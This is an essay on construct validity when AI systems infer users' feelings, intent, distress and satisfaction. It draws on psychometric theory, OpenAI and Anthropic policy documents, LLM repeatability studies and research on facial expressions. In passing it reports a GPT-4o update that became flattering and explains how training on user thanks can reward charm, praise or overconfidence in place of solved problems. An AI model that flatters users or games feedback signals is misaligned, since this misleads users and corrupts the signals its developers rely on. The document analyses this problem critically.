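# Construct validity when AI systems infer what their users feel, want and intend

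## What AI systems infer about their users

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude regularly infer what their users want, how they feel, whether they are in some kind of trouble and whether the last answer helped. The systems have no direct access to any of this and must rely on what users write, say or click. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty measuring attributes such as anxiety and intelligence. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after.

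A user asks an assistant how to stop a spreadsheet from turning part numbers into dates. After three answers fail, the user writes only "Fine, thanks, that's great." A system might infer sarcasm, frustration or a wish to stop, or it might take the words at face value and record a satisfied user. Several of these can be true together, since a tired person may want to leave and still mean the thanks. The user may even have found the right setting without help, in which case the thanks are sincere although none of the answers solved the problem.

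### Four kinds of user state

A user state is whatever is true of a user's mind at a given time. Developers mostly want to know about emotion, intent, distress and satisfaction. An emotion is a feeling such as anger, relief or boredom, usually brief and about something. Intent is what the user is trying to bring about, and an immediate goal may serve a further one. For example, a spreadsheet user may want the part numbers left unchanged so they can send a stock list to a supplier. Distress is suffering or disturbance serious enough that the person may need help. Satisfaction is the user's own judgement that a reply or a whole conversation gave them what they wanted.

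These categories overlap, and distress is the least clearly defined. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an effort to recognise distress that covers psychosis and mania as well as suicidal thinking, yet a person in a manic episode may feel wonderful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of an invented user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep, senses that universal truths are close, and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The user's emotion is pleasant, their intent is clear, and a list of cheap flights would probably satisfy them. OpenAI nevertheless wants the model to treat the message as a sign of mania, mention the lack of sleep, and suggest rest and a talk with a professional or someone the user trusts.

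Wellbeing is a condition that lasts for months or years and includes health, work, friendships and the ability to run one's own affairs. A single message carries little information about it. Wellbeing and satisfaction can also move in opposite directions. Someone who spends every evening in warm conversation with an assistant may rate each conversation highly but see less and less of their friends over a year.

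### From sign to action

Every time an AI system uses a user's state, it infers that state from a sign and then acts on the inference. A sign is anything observable, such as a word, a pause, a retyped question, a scowl on camera or a press of the thumbs-down button. In the spreadsheet case, the sign is four words together with the three failures before them, the inferred state might be frustration, and the action might be an apology or a fresh approach. The inference and the action can fail separately. A system may correctly infer that the user is frustrated and still respond badly, for example with a long apology when the user only wanted to leave.

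An AI system can make an inference about a user without recording it anywhere as a label. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. A chat assistant is a language model with further training in how to answer people. Complaints in human writing tend to draw apologies, so the model can produce an apology without a separate step that outputs "this user is frustrated". Other systems do produce a label, such as a score for signs of self-harm. "Inference" covers both cases, because in both the system's behaviour depends on a sign, such as a complaint, as it would if the system had drawn a conclusion about the user.

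These inferences are used in three places. The most familiar is live conversation, where the model adjusts its tone, content or willingness to help.

AI systems also make inferences about users for monitoring and safeguards, where some part of the system watches for signs of danger and changes what happens next. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in 2025 the company began routing the parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In October of that year, after further training, it began routing many of these conversations to a faster model. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. An inference can also affect later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier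 warning signs written by a specially trained model. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations, for a limited time and only where there is a serious safety concern. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These scores are good, but an error in a note could still affect a later reply. Some inferences also lead to human review. In 2025 OpenAI described a small team that reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others, could ban their accounts, and might refer an imminent threat to the police. At that time, the company did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy.

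The remaining place is training, where an inference about users can become the thing that a model learns to produce more of.

### How training on human feedback works

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers still have to teach it which of many plausible replies people would rather have. In the standard method, people look at two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a number, r, such that the gap between two numbers predicts which reply people will pick:

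P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is 50 per cent. A one-point gap raises the chance for the higher-scoring reply to about 73 per cent, and a two-point gap raises it to about 88. Once the reward model predicts human choices reasonably well, developers use it in place of human judges. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because training without one tends to produce strange replies that score well but that nobody likes.

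The judgements can come from paid raters, from another AI model or from users themselves. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses in ChatGPT as one of the signals it uses in training. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update that had become flattering after the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback. A button press is a kind of deliberate verdict. A developer could also do without the button by having a model estimate from the user's next message whether the user was pleased, then using that estimate as a reward in training. "Fine, thanks, that's great" would then count as a success or a failure depending on how well the model handles sarcasm.

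### What developers ask models to infer

Developers ask for these inferences in writing. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already shows how much inference the company expects. OpenAI has since revised the document, adding principles for teenage users in December 2025 and clarifying them in August 2026.

Many of the inferences AI systems make about their users concern intent. OpenAI wants its models to look past the literal wording of a request to its purpose, including goals the user hasn't stated. A user who pastes in an error message without a question presumably wants an explanation, and one who pastes code with failing tests presumably wants a fix. The model should detect when someone has probably left out a "not". It should weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the nuisance of a clarifying question, and lean towards caution where an action would be hard to undo.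 Before it has any evidence about the user, it should assume that they have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, mean well, and have a weak preference for truth, kindness and human flourishing. These defaults are guesses about people in general, which the model applies to the individual user until something in the conversation suggests otherwise.

The wording of a request can determine whether a model infers harmful intent. In one pair of examples, a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius gets the number, while a user who wants help building the bomb, and needs the same calculation to buy enough explosive, gets a refusal. OpenAI also forbids the model to ask what the user intends as a way of deciding whether to refuse. This rules out the most obvious check on the inference, though a weak one, since people with bad intentions can lie. OpenAI's stated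 reason for refusing is that helping would amount to endorsing the plan, which has some force even if the user was never going to build anything.

OpenAI instructs its models to act on indirect signs of distress. A remark that everyone might be better off if the speaker went away should get the same supportive response as an open statement of suicidal intent. So should an ambiguous request in a worrying context, such as when a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI counts a sympathetic reply that names the hardware store as a violation. Small differences in wording can also change which response is right. If a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts, the model should explore the idea gently without agreeing. If the user adds that this is becoming stressful and asks why the newscasters have picked them out, the model should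 suggest talking to a clinician or a trusted person and say where to find a crisis line. OpenAI marks the gentle exploration as inadequate in this second case.

OpenAI's Model Spec also covers users' wellbeing. The model should support the user's ties to other people, even if the user thinks of it as a companion, and may push back on a request that runs against the user's best interests "as reasonably inferred from the context". But it must not diagnose or pretend to know what the user is going through, and it must leave the final decision to the user. It may suggest ways to approach a difficult colleague, but may never message the colleague on its own initiative. So the model has to act on a guess about the user's mind without presenting that guess as knowledge.

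Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a new constitution for its models in January 2026. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and wants all other training and instructions to agree with its letter and spirit. The document offers advice on hard cases, including how to balance honesty with compassion. It is difficult to see how a model could do this without some estimate of how the user feels and will take the truth. The constitution is also relevant to the reward, because the company uses the text directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

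Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on the company's own test of compliance with the Model Spec.

### Does the inference follow the state or the sign?

Suppose two users each get three failed answers from an assistant and then write "Fine, thanks, that's great". One is furious, while the other has found the right setting without help and is being polite. Two other users are equally furious, but one swears at the assistant and the other stays courteous. If a system's inferences vary with the user's state, it will distinguish the furious user from the contented one despite their identical words, and it will treat the swearing and courteous users alike. If its inferences vary only with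 the user's wording, it will do the reverse.

No system could pass this test perfectly, because two identical transcripts contain the same information, whoever typed them. Signs are still useful. People who swear at software are probably angry more often than people who don't, and a guess based on such patterns will often be right. Evaluators can reasonably ask how closely a system's inferences track users' states across many users, and whether they still do when the usual link between sign and state fails, as it may with someone who jokes about everything or writes in a second language.

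Tests built from written examples can't show how many real people who send similar messages are in danger. To find that out, somebody has to ask them, examine them or learn later what happened to them. The user who asks about rope in the Model Spec is invented, and OpenAI has stipulated what the user's words imply, so there is no actual state of mind against which to check the model's inference. Much the same is true of the tests that OpenAI reported in 2026, which counted how often a model gave the intended safe response in conversations that emulated high-risk situations. A high score is still useful, because it means that the model responds to certain signs as the company and its clinical advisers think it should.

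A person who has lost a job and can't pay the rent may be moving out and need the rope to tie a mattress to the roof of a car. OpenAI's policy could still be right even if most such users were moving house, because an unneeded kind word does much less harm than a missed warning sign. But that would justify the action without showing that the inference is good. The quality of the inference matters more when the action has more serious consequences. An automatic trigger repeats the same mistake for everyone who writes in the same way, and it misses the person in danger who writes cheerfully.

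Training makes this problem worse because a model's replies affect the signs of satisfaction it receives. An assistant can earn thanks by fixing the spreadsheet, but also by being charming about its failure, praising the question, or sounding so sure that the user doesn't test the answer until later. A reward based on thanks credits all of these equally, and training will strengthen whichever works most reliably. A sign that tracked satisfaction fairly well before training may therefore track it less well after being used as the target.

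## What it takes to measure a mental state

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what evidence a publisher should have before selling a psychological test. The answer was easy for some tests, such as aptitude tests, because an employer can compare the scores with how well people later do the job. A test of anxiety can't be checked this way, because there is no sample of pure anxiety to compare the scores with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out the committee's proposal for such cases, and most later argument about measuring mental states starts from their paper.

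### Networks of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance. Researchers give a construct meaning by stating how it relates to other things, both observable and unobservable. Cronbach and Meehl call these relations a nomological network. Evidence for a test's validity comes from checking whether its scores match the network's predictions.

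In one of their examples, a test's scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here a quarter.) The figure needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant, such as that it measures academic ambition. Ambition looks unlikely if the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Even then, researchers accept the anxiety interpretation only provisionally and never prove it.

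For a model that scores distress in chat messages, a reasonable nomological network would predict higher scores after a bereavement, lower scores as a crisis passes, and rough agreement with a clinical interview. But people with different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test is valid and the first that it isn't. "Distress" has this problem too. A close match with a depression questionnaire would be weak evidence of validity for a system that is also supposed to notice mania.

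Language models could easily repeat a failure found in several studies of empathy. These studies scored a judge's empathy by how well the judge, after briefly observing someone, predicted that person's questionnaire answers. A mathematical analysis then showed that the scores depended partly on how the judge saw people in general, so a judge could score high without being skilled at reading the particular person. Similarly, a model that assumed everyone contacting a bank's helpline was mildly annoyed might be right most of the time without using anything in the message.

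### Two states, two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a procedure for separating an attribute from the method of measuring it. They argued that every score reflects both. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same attribute. A measure has discriminant evidence when it doesn't correlate too highly with measures of other attributes. The procedure requires at least two attributes and two methods.

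Data from earlier studies were discouraging. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children seem to have rated classmates mainly by whether they liked them.

The same check works for AI systems. Suppose a thousand users report their distress and dissatisfaction after a conversation, and a language model scores both from the transcript. The numbers below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, meaning each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself.

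| | Distress, self-report | Dissatisfaction, self-report | Distress, model | Dissatisfaction, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, self-report | (0.81) | | | |
| Dissatisfaction, self-report | 0.35 | (0.81) | | |
| Distress, model | 0.30 | 0.13 | (0.95) | |
| Dissatisfaction, model | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.70 | (0.95) |

The model's scores correlate at 0.30 with the matching self-reports, which is weak but higher than the 0.13 for the mismatched ones, so the scores reflect something specific to each state. But the model's two scores correlate with each other at 0.70, far more strongly than either does with the self-reports. Under Campbell and Fiske's criterion, each score should correlate more strongly with the matching self-report than with the model's other score. They thought that most measures of individual differences would fail this test.

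If the self-reports contain only the real state plus random noise, most of the 0.70 comes from the method. On that assumption, each self-report correlates with its state at √0.81 = 0.9, and the two states correlate with each other at 0.35 / 0.81, or about 0.43. Each of the model's scores correlates with the state it is named after at 0.30 / 0.9, or about 0.33. If the two scores had nothing in common except those states, they would correlate at only 0.33 × 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.05. The remaining 0.65 must come from something else the scores share, perhaps a general impression of negative tone. A developer who saw only the model's scores would think that distress and dissatisfaction nearly always occur together, and might try to relieve distress by fixing dissatisfaction.

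This calculation leans heavily on the self-reports. If they tracked the real states badly, the model could be doing better than 0.33.

### Whether validity belongs to the test or to its use

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on scores, not a property of the test itself. He used "score" for any coding of observed behaviour, which would cover a model's label for a chat message. A measure can be too narrow, like a distress score that responds only to open talk of suicide. It can also respond to things outside the construct, like a distress score that rises when someone writes in clumsy English.

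Messick counted the social consequences of using a score as part of construct validity, but he distinguished harm caused by faulty measurement from harm caused by policy. A safeguard that keeps interrupting people because they write in a second language causes the first kind, while an employer who dismisses employees whom a system has correctly identified as distressed causes the second.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, the employer is misusing a valid test. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, compares validity to truth and validation to verification. Whether a test is valid therefore doesn't depend on how much evidence anyone has gathered for it.

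Borsboom and colleagues also object to relying on correlation. If measuring something meant only correlating with it, almost everything would measure everything else to some extent. For example, a system might learn that customers on an old phone contract are usually frustrated, and score them accordingly. Its scores might correlate quite well with frustration and fit into a network of predictions, even though no customer's feelings affected them. Cronbach and Meehl would look for a prediction that fails, such as the prediction that the score will change when a customer's mood changes during a call. Borsboom and colleagues would have researchers study how the feeling affects the customer's words and how those words affect the score.

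The simpler definition still requires judgement, because whether a test "measures" something depends on which theory of measurement one accepts. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that neither logic nor data can settle that choice. Under the strictest theory they consider, IQ scores measure nothing, while under a very loose one, every test validly measures its own average score. They admit, with surprise, that this supports Messick's view that validity involves norms and values.

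For AI systems, it seems best to use both definitions. The causal definition applies to the inference, where the question is whether the score would have been different if the user had felt differently. Messick's definition applies to what the system does next.

### Reliability and three statistics

Reliability is the consistency of a score when someone measures the same material again or with another instrument. Random noise limits validity because a score's correlation with anything else can't normally exceed the square root of its reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.25 can therefore normally correlate at most 0.5 with even a perfect criterion. High reliability doesn't make a score valid, however. A program that counted the words in a message and labeled the total "distress" would give the same result every time without measuring distress.

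Researchers use different statistics for different kinds of score. For categories, such as "distressed" and "not distressed", they often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each flag six messages in a hundred, but both flag only two of the same messages. They agree on 92 of the hundred, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 89. Kappa is therefore only 0.29, which means the models achieve 29 per cent of the agreement available beyond chance.

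The concordance correlation is for scores on a continuous scale. An ordinary correlation ignores constant differences, so two instruments can correlate perfectly although one always reads higher. The concordance correlation penalises differences in average and spread:

ρc = 2 × covariance / (variance of x + variance of y + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

Suppose two sets of scores each have a standard deviation of 2, and every score in one set is two points higher than the matching score in the other. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the concordance correlation is 0.67, because it reaches 1 only when the scores are identical.

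The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items rather than from noise in repeated measurements of the same item. For single scores, an ICC of 0.80 means that about 80 per cent of the variation comes from differences between items. The ICC for the average of several measurements is nearly always higher.

### How repeatable are inferred user states?

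Developers rarely apply these checks to language models. Low, Mair and colleagues argue in *Text Psychometrics* that no researcher would publish a questionnaire without evidence of its reliability and validity, yet researchers who score mental states from text usually report only how well a model predicts labels assigned by people. They cite an exception, a 2022 study of a model for detecting paranoia in text. The model's scores were stable on retesting, rose with clinical ratings of paranoia and fell with measures of anxiety and depression.

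Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States*, tested repeatability at Orange Research in Warsaw. They divided 15 anonymised Polish call-centre calls, 52 minutes in all, into 552 segments. Three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) received the recordings with accurate transcripts and written definitions of what to measure. Each model processed the same material four times under the same settings, which allowed little randomness in the output. Since the calls never changed, any difference between runs came from the model.

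The 213 metrics ranged from emotion, personality and intention to the length of a sentence. Krzemińska and colleagues called a metric excellent if its ICC was at least 0.90. On single runs, 46 metrics reached that standard with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 88 with GPT-4o audio and 126 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 31, or 14.6 per cent, reached it with all three. Another 26 were poor (below 0.50) with all three.

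Many of the consistently reliable metrics were counts and lengths, such as the number of words in a turn, which can be computed without a language model. Valence, the pleasantness of the speaker's feeling, was also fairly reliable, with an ICC between 0.88 and 0.93. For the change in valence from one turn to the next, the ICC was only 0.05 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, slightly below zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.25 with GPT-4o audio. Part of the reason is that subtracting one noisy score from another removes much of the signal and keeps the noise. If two neighbouring scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate with each other at 0.8, their difference has a reliability of only 0.5, and the observed figures are lower still. This matters for a live assistant, which would use the change in valence to judge whether its last reply had upset someone.

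A newer model was sometimes less consistent than its predecessor. Scores for the caller's extraversion had an ICC of 0.998 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.72 with its successor. Even the 0.998 shows only that the model judged a stranger's personality consistently from a phone call of a few minutes. Krzemińska and colleagues did not ask the callers anything, and they say they did not test whether any model's scores were correct.

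Fifteen calls from one kind of service is a small sample, and ICCs depend on how much the callers really differ. If they sounded much alike, even modest noise would produce a low figure. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better, but a developer would have to check this for each metric, and again after each change of model.

### Single scores, averages and agreement between models

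When Krzemińska and colleagues averaged the four runs, the number of metrics that were excellent with all three models rose from 31 to 89. For k runs and a single-run reliability of r, the reliability of the average is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the stability of the user frustration score rose from 0.55 for a single run to 0.83 for the average of four, as the formula predicts. A company that studies old calls has time to run a model four times. A system that must reply within a second or two usually has only one score, and the stability of an average can't justify a decision based on that score.

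A frustration score that is too noisy to use on any one person can still help a developer compare two versions of an assistant over 100,000 conversations. Averaging largely cancels random errors, but it doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. For example, if the new version leads people to write more politely, average frustration will appear to fall whether or not anyone feels better.

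Krzemińska and colleagues also checked whether the models gave the same values. Only nine of the 31 metrics that were stable on single runs showed near-ideal agreement between every pair of models, as did 19 of the 89 stable averages. For continuous metrics, near-ideal agreement meant an average gap of no more than 5 per cent of the metric's range. So a metric can be very stable in each of three models and have a different value in each.

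It is generous to treat agreement between models as a rough counterpart to convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske put reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, at one end of a continuum and validity, which is agreement between very different methods, at the other. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text and often from similar human judgements about good answers. If two of them have learned that "great, thanks" means satisfaction, they will agree that a sarcastic customer is satisfied, and both will be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because when two models give different values for the same quantity, at least one of them is mistaken.

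### Self-report as a criterion

The alternative is to ask the user, but self-report has well-known faults. Someone who rates a week of conversations on Friday is relying on memory. People also adjust their answers to manage the impression they make. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which test scores shifted when people were told to look good to an employer instead of to tell the truth. A user who thinks a company will read the answer has a similar incentive. Some people struggle to put their feelings into words, which psychologists call alexithymia, and may report a headache or say they are fine.

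Ratings by other people don't settle whether a self-report is accurate. Campbell compared naval officers' ratings of their own leadership with ratings by their subordinates. Only one of 11 qualities showed a higher correlation between the two sets of ratings than unrelated qualities did, and that correlation was 0.29. The officers may have flattered themselves, or their subordinates may have seen only part of what they did, and the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

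The weight self-report deserves depends on the mental state being measured. Satisfaction is the user's own judgement, so an honest, immediate answer is close to the best possible criterion. People have evidence about their passing emotions that nobody else has, although they may describe those emotions badly. With intent, people usually know their immediate goal but may hide it. Self-report is weakest for distress that impairs judgement, such as mania, for which a clinical interview is a better standard.

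### Is there a fact to track?

All this assumes that a state is there to be measured. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people partly construct their emotions by applying concepts to what is happening in and around them. The spreadsheet user whose assistant has failed three times may have a tight chest, an unpleasant feeling and an urge to close the window. Whether this is frustration, embarrassment or tiredness might depend on how the user interprets it. If the user hasn't interpreted it yet, there may be no fact about which of the three it is, and so no fact for a model's output of "frustration" to match.

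This is a serious difficulty for the definition in *The Concept of Validity*, which requires the attribute to exist, but it doesn't make every interpretation of the feeling acceptable. Debts exist only because people have the concept of owing, and they still cause people to sell their houses. The unpleasantness and the urge to leave were real however the user interpreted them. Once the user has come to see the feeling as frustration with the assistant, that understanding can change what they write and do next, which is enough to satisfy the causal definition.

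Some claims about users are safer than others. "This person feels bad" is more likely to be definitely true or false than "this person is disappointed rather than annoyed". Whether a fine-grained label fits also depends on the user's own emotional concepts, which may differ from those of the people who wrote the training text. Asking users how they feel can also partly produce the state being recorded, since a user who has to choose between "frustrated" and "confused" on a form may settle on one of them only then.

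Cronbach and Meehl would have expected this vagueness. They thought psychologists could say what anxiety is only once they knew all the laws involving it. Until then, psychologists would have to work with a loose idea that research might revise.

### What an imperfect criterion can show

Checking models against self-report is still useful for comparing them. Suppose that model A's distress scores correlate with users' self-reports at 0.50 and model B's at 0.30. If the errors in the self-reports are unrelated to the errors in either model, each correlation equals the model's correlation with the real state multiplied by the same unknown number, which reflects the quality of the self-reports. That number cancels when the two correlations are divided, so model A's correlation with real distress is five-thirds of model B's, however noisy the self-reports are.

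The assumption about errors can fail because a user who hides distress on the questionnaire has probably hidden it in the conversation too. A model that takes cheerful wording at face value will then agree with the questionnaire and seem more accurate than it is. Experiments offer some protection. Cronbach and Meehl suggest producing a state deliberately and seeing whether the test detects the change. For example, a researcher could give half of a group of volunteers an assistant that fails three times and the other half one that works. Not every volunteer in the first half will be frustrated, but if the average frustration score were the same for both halves, that would be evidence against the score's validity.

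A new instrument can even become more trusted than the criterion that first supported it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and the first reason to trust a mercury thermometer was that the mercury rose when things felt hotter. Touch was a poor criterion, but different observers agreed on thermometer readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. People now trust a thermometer over their own sense of touch when the two differ.

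A model's reading of distress could in principle have the same standing. Its scores would have to be repeatable, and the model would also have to succeed where self-report fails, for instance by identifying people who said they were fine but whom a clinician, without seeing the score, later found to be in serious difficulty.

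## Reading emotion from faces

Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether a face shows what a person feels. The argument matters even for AI systems that only read text, because researchers have studied questions about faces that few have studied for chat messages, such as how often an emotion produces the expected sign. Much of the argument depends on the difference between felt emotion, which a person has, and perceived emotion, which an observer attributes to them. For example, customers may see a smiling shop assistant as happy when she is bored.

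### Ekman's view and the experiments behind it

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that a few emotions each have a facial expression that people everywhere make and recognise. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Anger, for instance, is supposed to go with lowered brows, tense eyelids and tightened lips. Ekman also argued that people follow "display rules" learned from their culture, so an angry person doesn't always look like this and may smile at a manager they are furious with.

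Some of the best-known evidence comes from Papua New Guinea, where Ekman asked members of a preliterate group to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans then judged the expressions. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review from 2026, describes the Americans as highly accurate, but the detailed figures are more mixed. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that 34 American students watched videotaped poses by nine people and chose from six emotion words, so guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. The students picked the intended word 73 per cent of the time for happiness, 68 for sadness, 51 for anger and 46 for disgust, but only 27 for surprise and 18 for fear.

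Most later experiments used photographs of people posing the expected face for an emotion, which participants matched to one word from a short list. With one standard set of photographs, adults choose the expected word about 80 per cent of the time, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2002 meta-analysis that pooled 87 studies and more than 22,000 people from over 20 cultures. Depending on the emotion, average agreement ranged from about 72 to 93 per cent when people judged faces from their own culture, and from 58 to 88 per cent when they judged faces from other cultures.

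Any theory has to explain these high figures. But most of the people in the photographs were posing an emotion at the experimenter's request, not feeling it, and the requested emotion counted as the correct answer. The figures therefore measure agreement about what an angry face looks like, which is not evidence of how people look when they are angry.

Giving people a short list of words or faces to choose from raises agreement too. Someone who hears a story about anger and must choose between a scowl and a smile can simply rule out the smile. Matching tasks can even make people appear to recognise invented emotions from made-up expressions. Agreement drops when participants supply their own words. In one study, speakers of several languages freely labelled photographs of faces. For the faces closest to the six standard expressions, they gave the expected word or a synonym about 25 to 49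 per cent of the time.

Agreement is weaker still in some small societies with little exposure to Western culture. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tend to interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face, which Ekman assigned to fear, as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception. These results count against universal recognition, but they too are about perceived emotion. The Hadza could disagree with Americans about a photograph and still make the same face when frightened.

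### Four criteria for reading a face

In the 2019 review, Barrett and her four co-authors set aside the rival theories of emotion, including her own. They asked whether the evidence was good enough for the courts, schools, technology companies and others who wanted to use it. They proposed four criteria that a facial movement must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it.

The first criterion, called reliability, is how often the expected face appears when a person has the emotion. Medical researchers would call this sensitivity, and it is different from reliability in the sense of consistency. The second criterion is specificity. If people also scowl when concentrating, confused or suffering from indigestion, a scowl has low specificity as a sign of anger. Generalisability requires both results to hold in other studies, in everyday life and in other populations. Validity requires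 independent evidence that the person is in the emotional state.

For the first two criteria, Barrett and colleagues take thresholds from earlier researchers on both sides of the debate. They count rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 as moderate and 20 to 39 as weak. These thresholds are conventions, but they are more useful than the usual test of whether the expected face appears more often than chance. A face can appear well above chance and still be absent most of the time.

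Validity is the hardest criterion to meet, and studies of faces almost never address it. No bodily measurement identifies anger. An angry person's skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore rely on self-report, or on their own assumption that a snake frightens people and an insult angers them. Babies cannot say whether they are angry. In a 1983 study, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and treated the resulting scowl as an expression of anger. Members of the team later concluded that these facial movements accompany distress in general.

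### How often the expected face appears

To find out what faces people make when they feel an emotion, researchers typically show them a film clip or put them in a situation meant to provoke one, ask how they feel and record their faces. Trained coders then describe the recordings with the Facial Action Coding System, which divides expressions into numbered movements, such as lowering the brows, and assigns them no emotional meaning.

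Barrett and colleagues relied on a meta-analysis of 76 such studies with 4,487 participants. The expected face appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, and in 11 to 35 per cent for individual emotions. Durán and Fernández-Dols, who had done that work, later published a fuller version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), which separated complete expressions from partial ones. The complete expression appeared in only 13 per cent of episodes, so a detector that required it would miss about seven in eight. The figure rose to 23 per cent when they included partial expressions. The strength of the reported emotion correlated with the strength of the expression at 0.30, and the link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

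People match the theory much better when they pose. Researchers asked students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States to imagine 22 situations and show how they would express what they felt. For awe, the students imagined suddenly coming upon a huge waterfall, and *The expression of awe* reports that those in the five countries shared 63 per cent of the elements of the expression. Such results are good evidence of shared beliefs about expressions but weaker evidence about faces during real emotion, because people who pose may be following the same stereotype as the people who judge the photographs.

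Laboratory emotions are often mild, and a film clip may not change anyone's expression. Two studies avoided this problem by observing judo fighters who had just won their matches. Many people take the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the skin around the eyes, as the mark of genuine happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study, all of them while interacting with other people, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Engaging with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

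Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same meta-analysis. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), they point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left amusement out of their main analysis of happiness, along with studies that followed changes within the same person, and argue that including these would have made the association stronger.

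Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is strong evidence that emotions and facial movements are connected, which is what a theorist wants to know. But the two measures share only 9 per cent of their variation, so the correlation is little help to someone judging one face. Measurement error hides part of the connection, but probably not most of it. If the reliability were 0.81 for the self-reports and 0.80 for the coding of faces, the correlation without that error would be about 0.37.

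The objection about changes within a person seems more important in practice. Some people scowl often and others hardly move their faces, which weakens any comparison between strangers. A system that had learned one person's habits might do considerably better, if it could find out what that person felt while it was learning.

### Professional actors

Ordinary people asked to "look angry" may fall back on a stereotype, so Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues (2021) studied actors instead in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*. They used photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who gave well-known actors detailed scenarios without naming an emotion. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley.

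Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* reports that the researchers used 604 of the 731 photographs, leaving out those in which hands or a tilted head made the face impossible to code. A group of 839 volunteers read the scenarios without seeing the faces and rated how strongly each would evoke each of 13 emotions. The researchers used the median ratings to decide which emotion each scenario represented. Three experts coded the facial movements, and the researchers used machine learning to look for patterns that went with each emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions with even moderate sensitivity and specificity.

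Another 842 volunteers rated the faces alone, and 845 rated each face together with its scenario. Ratings of the pairs followed the scenarios much more than the faces, which suggests that the faces did not carry most of the emotional meaning.

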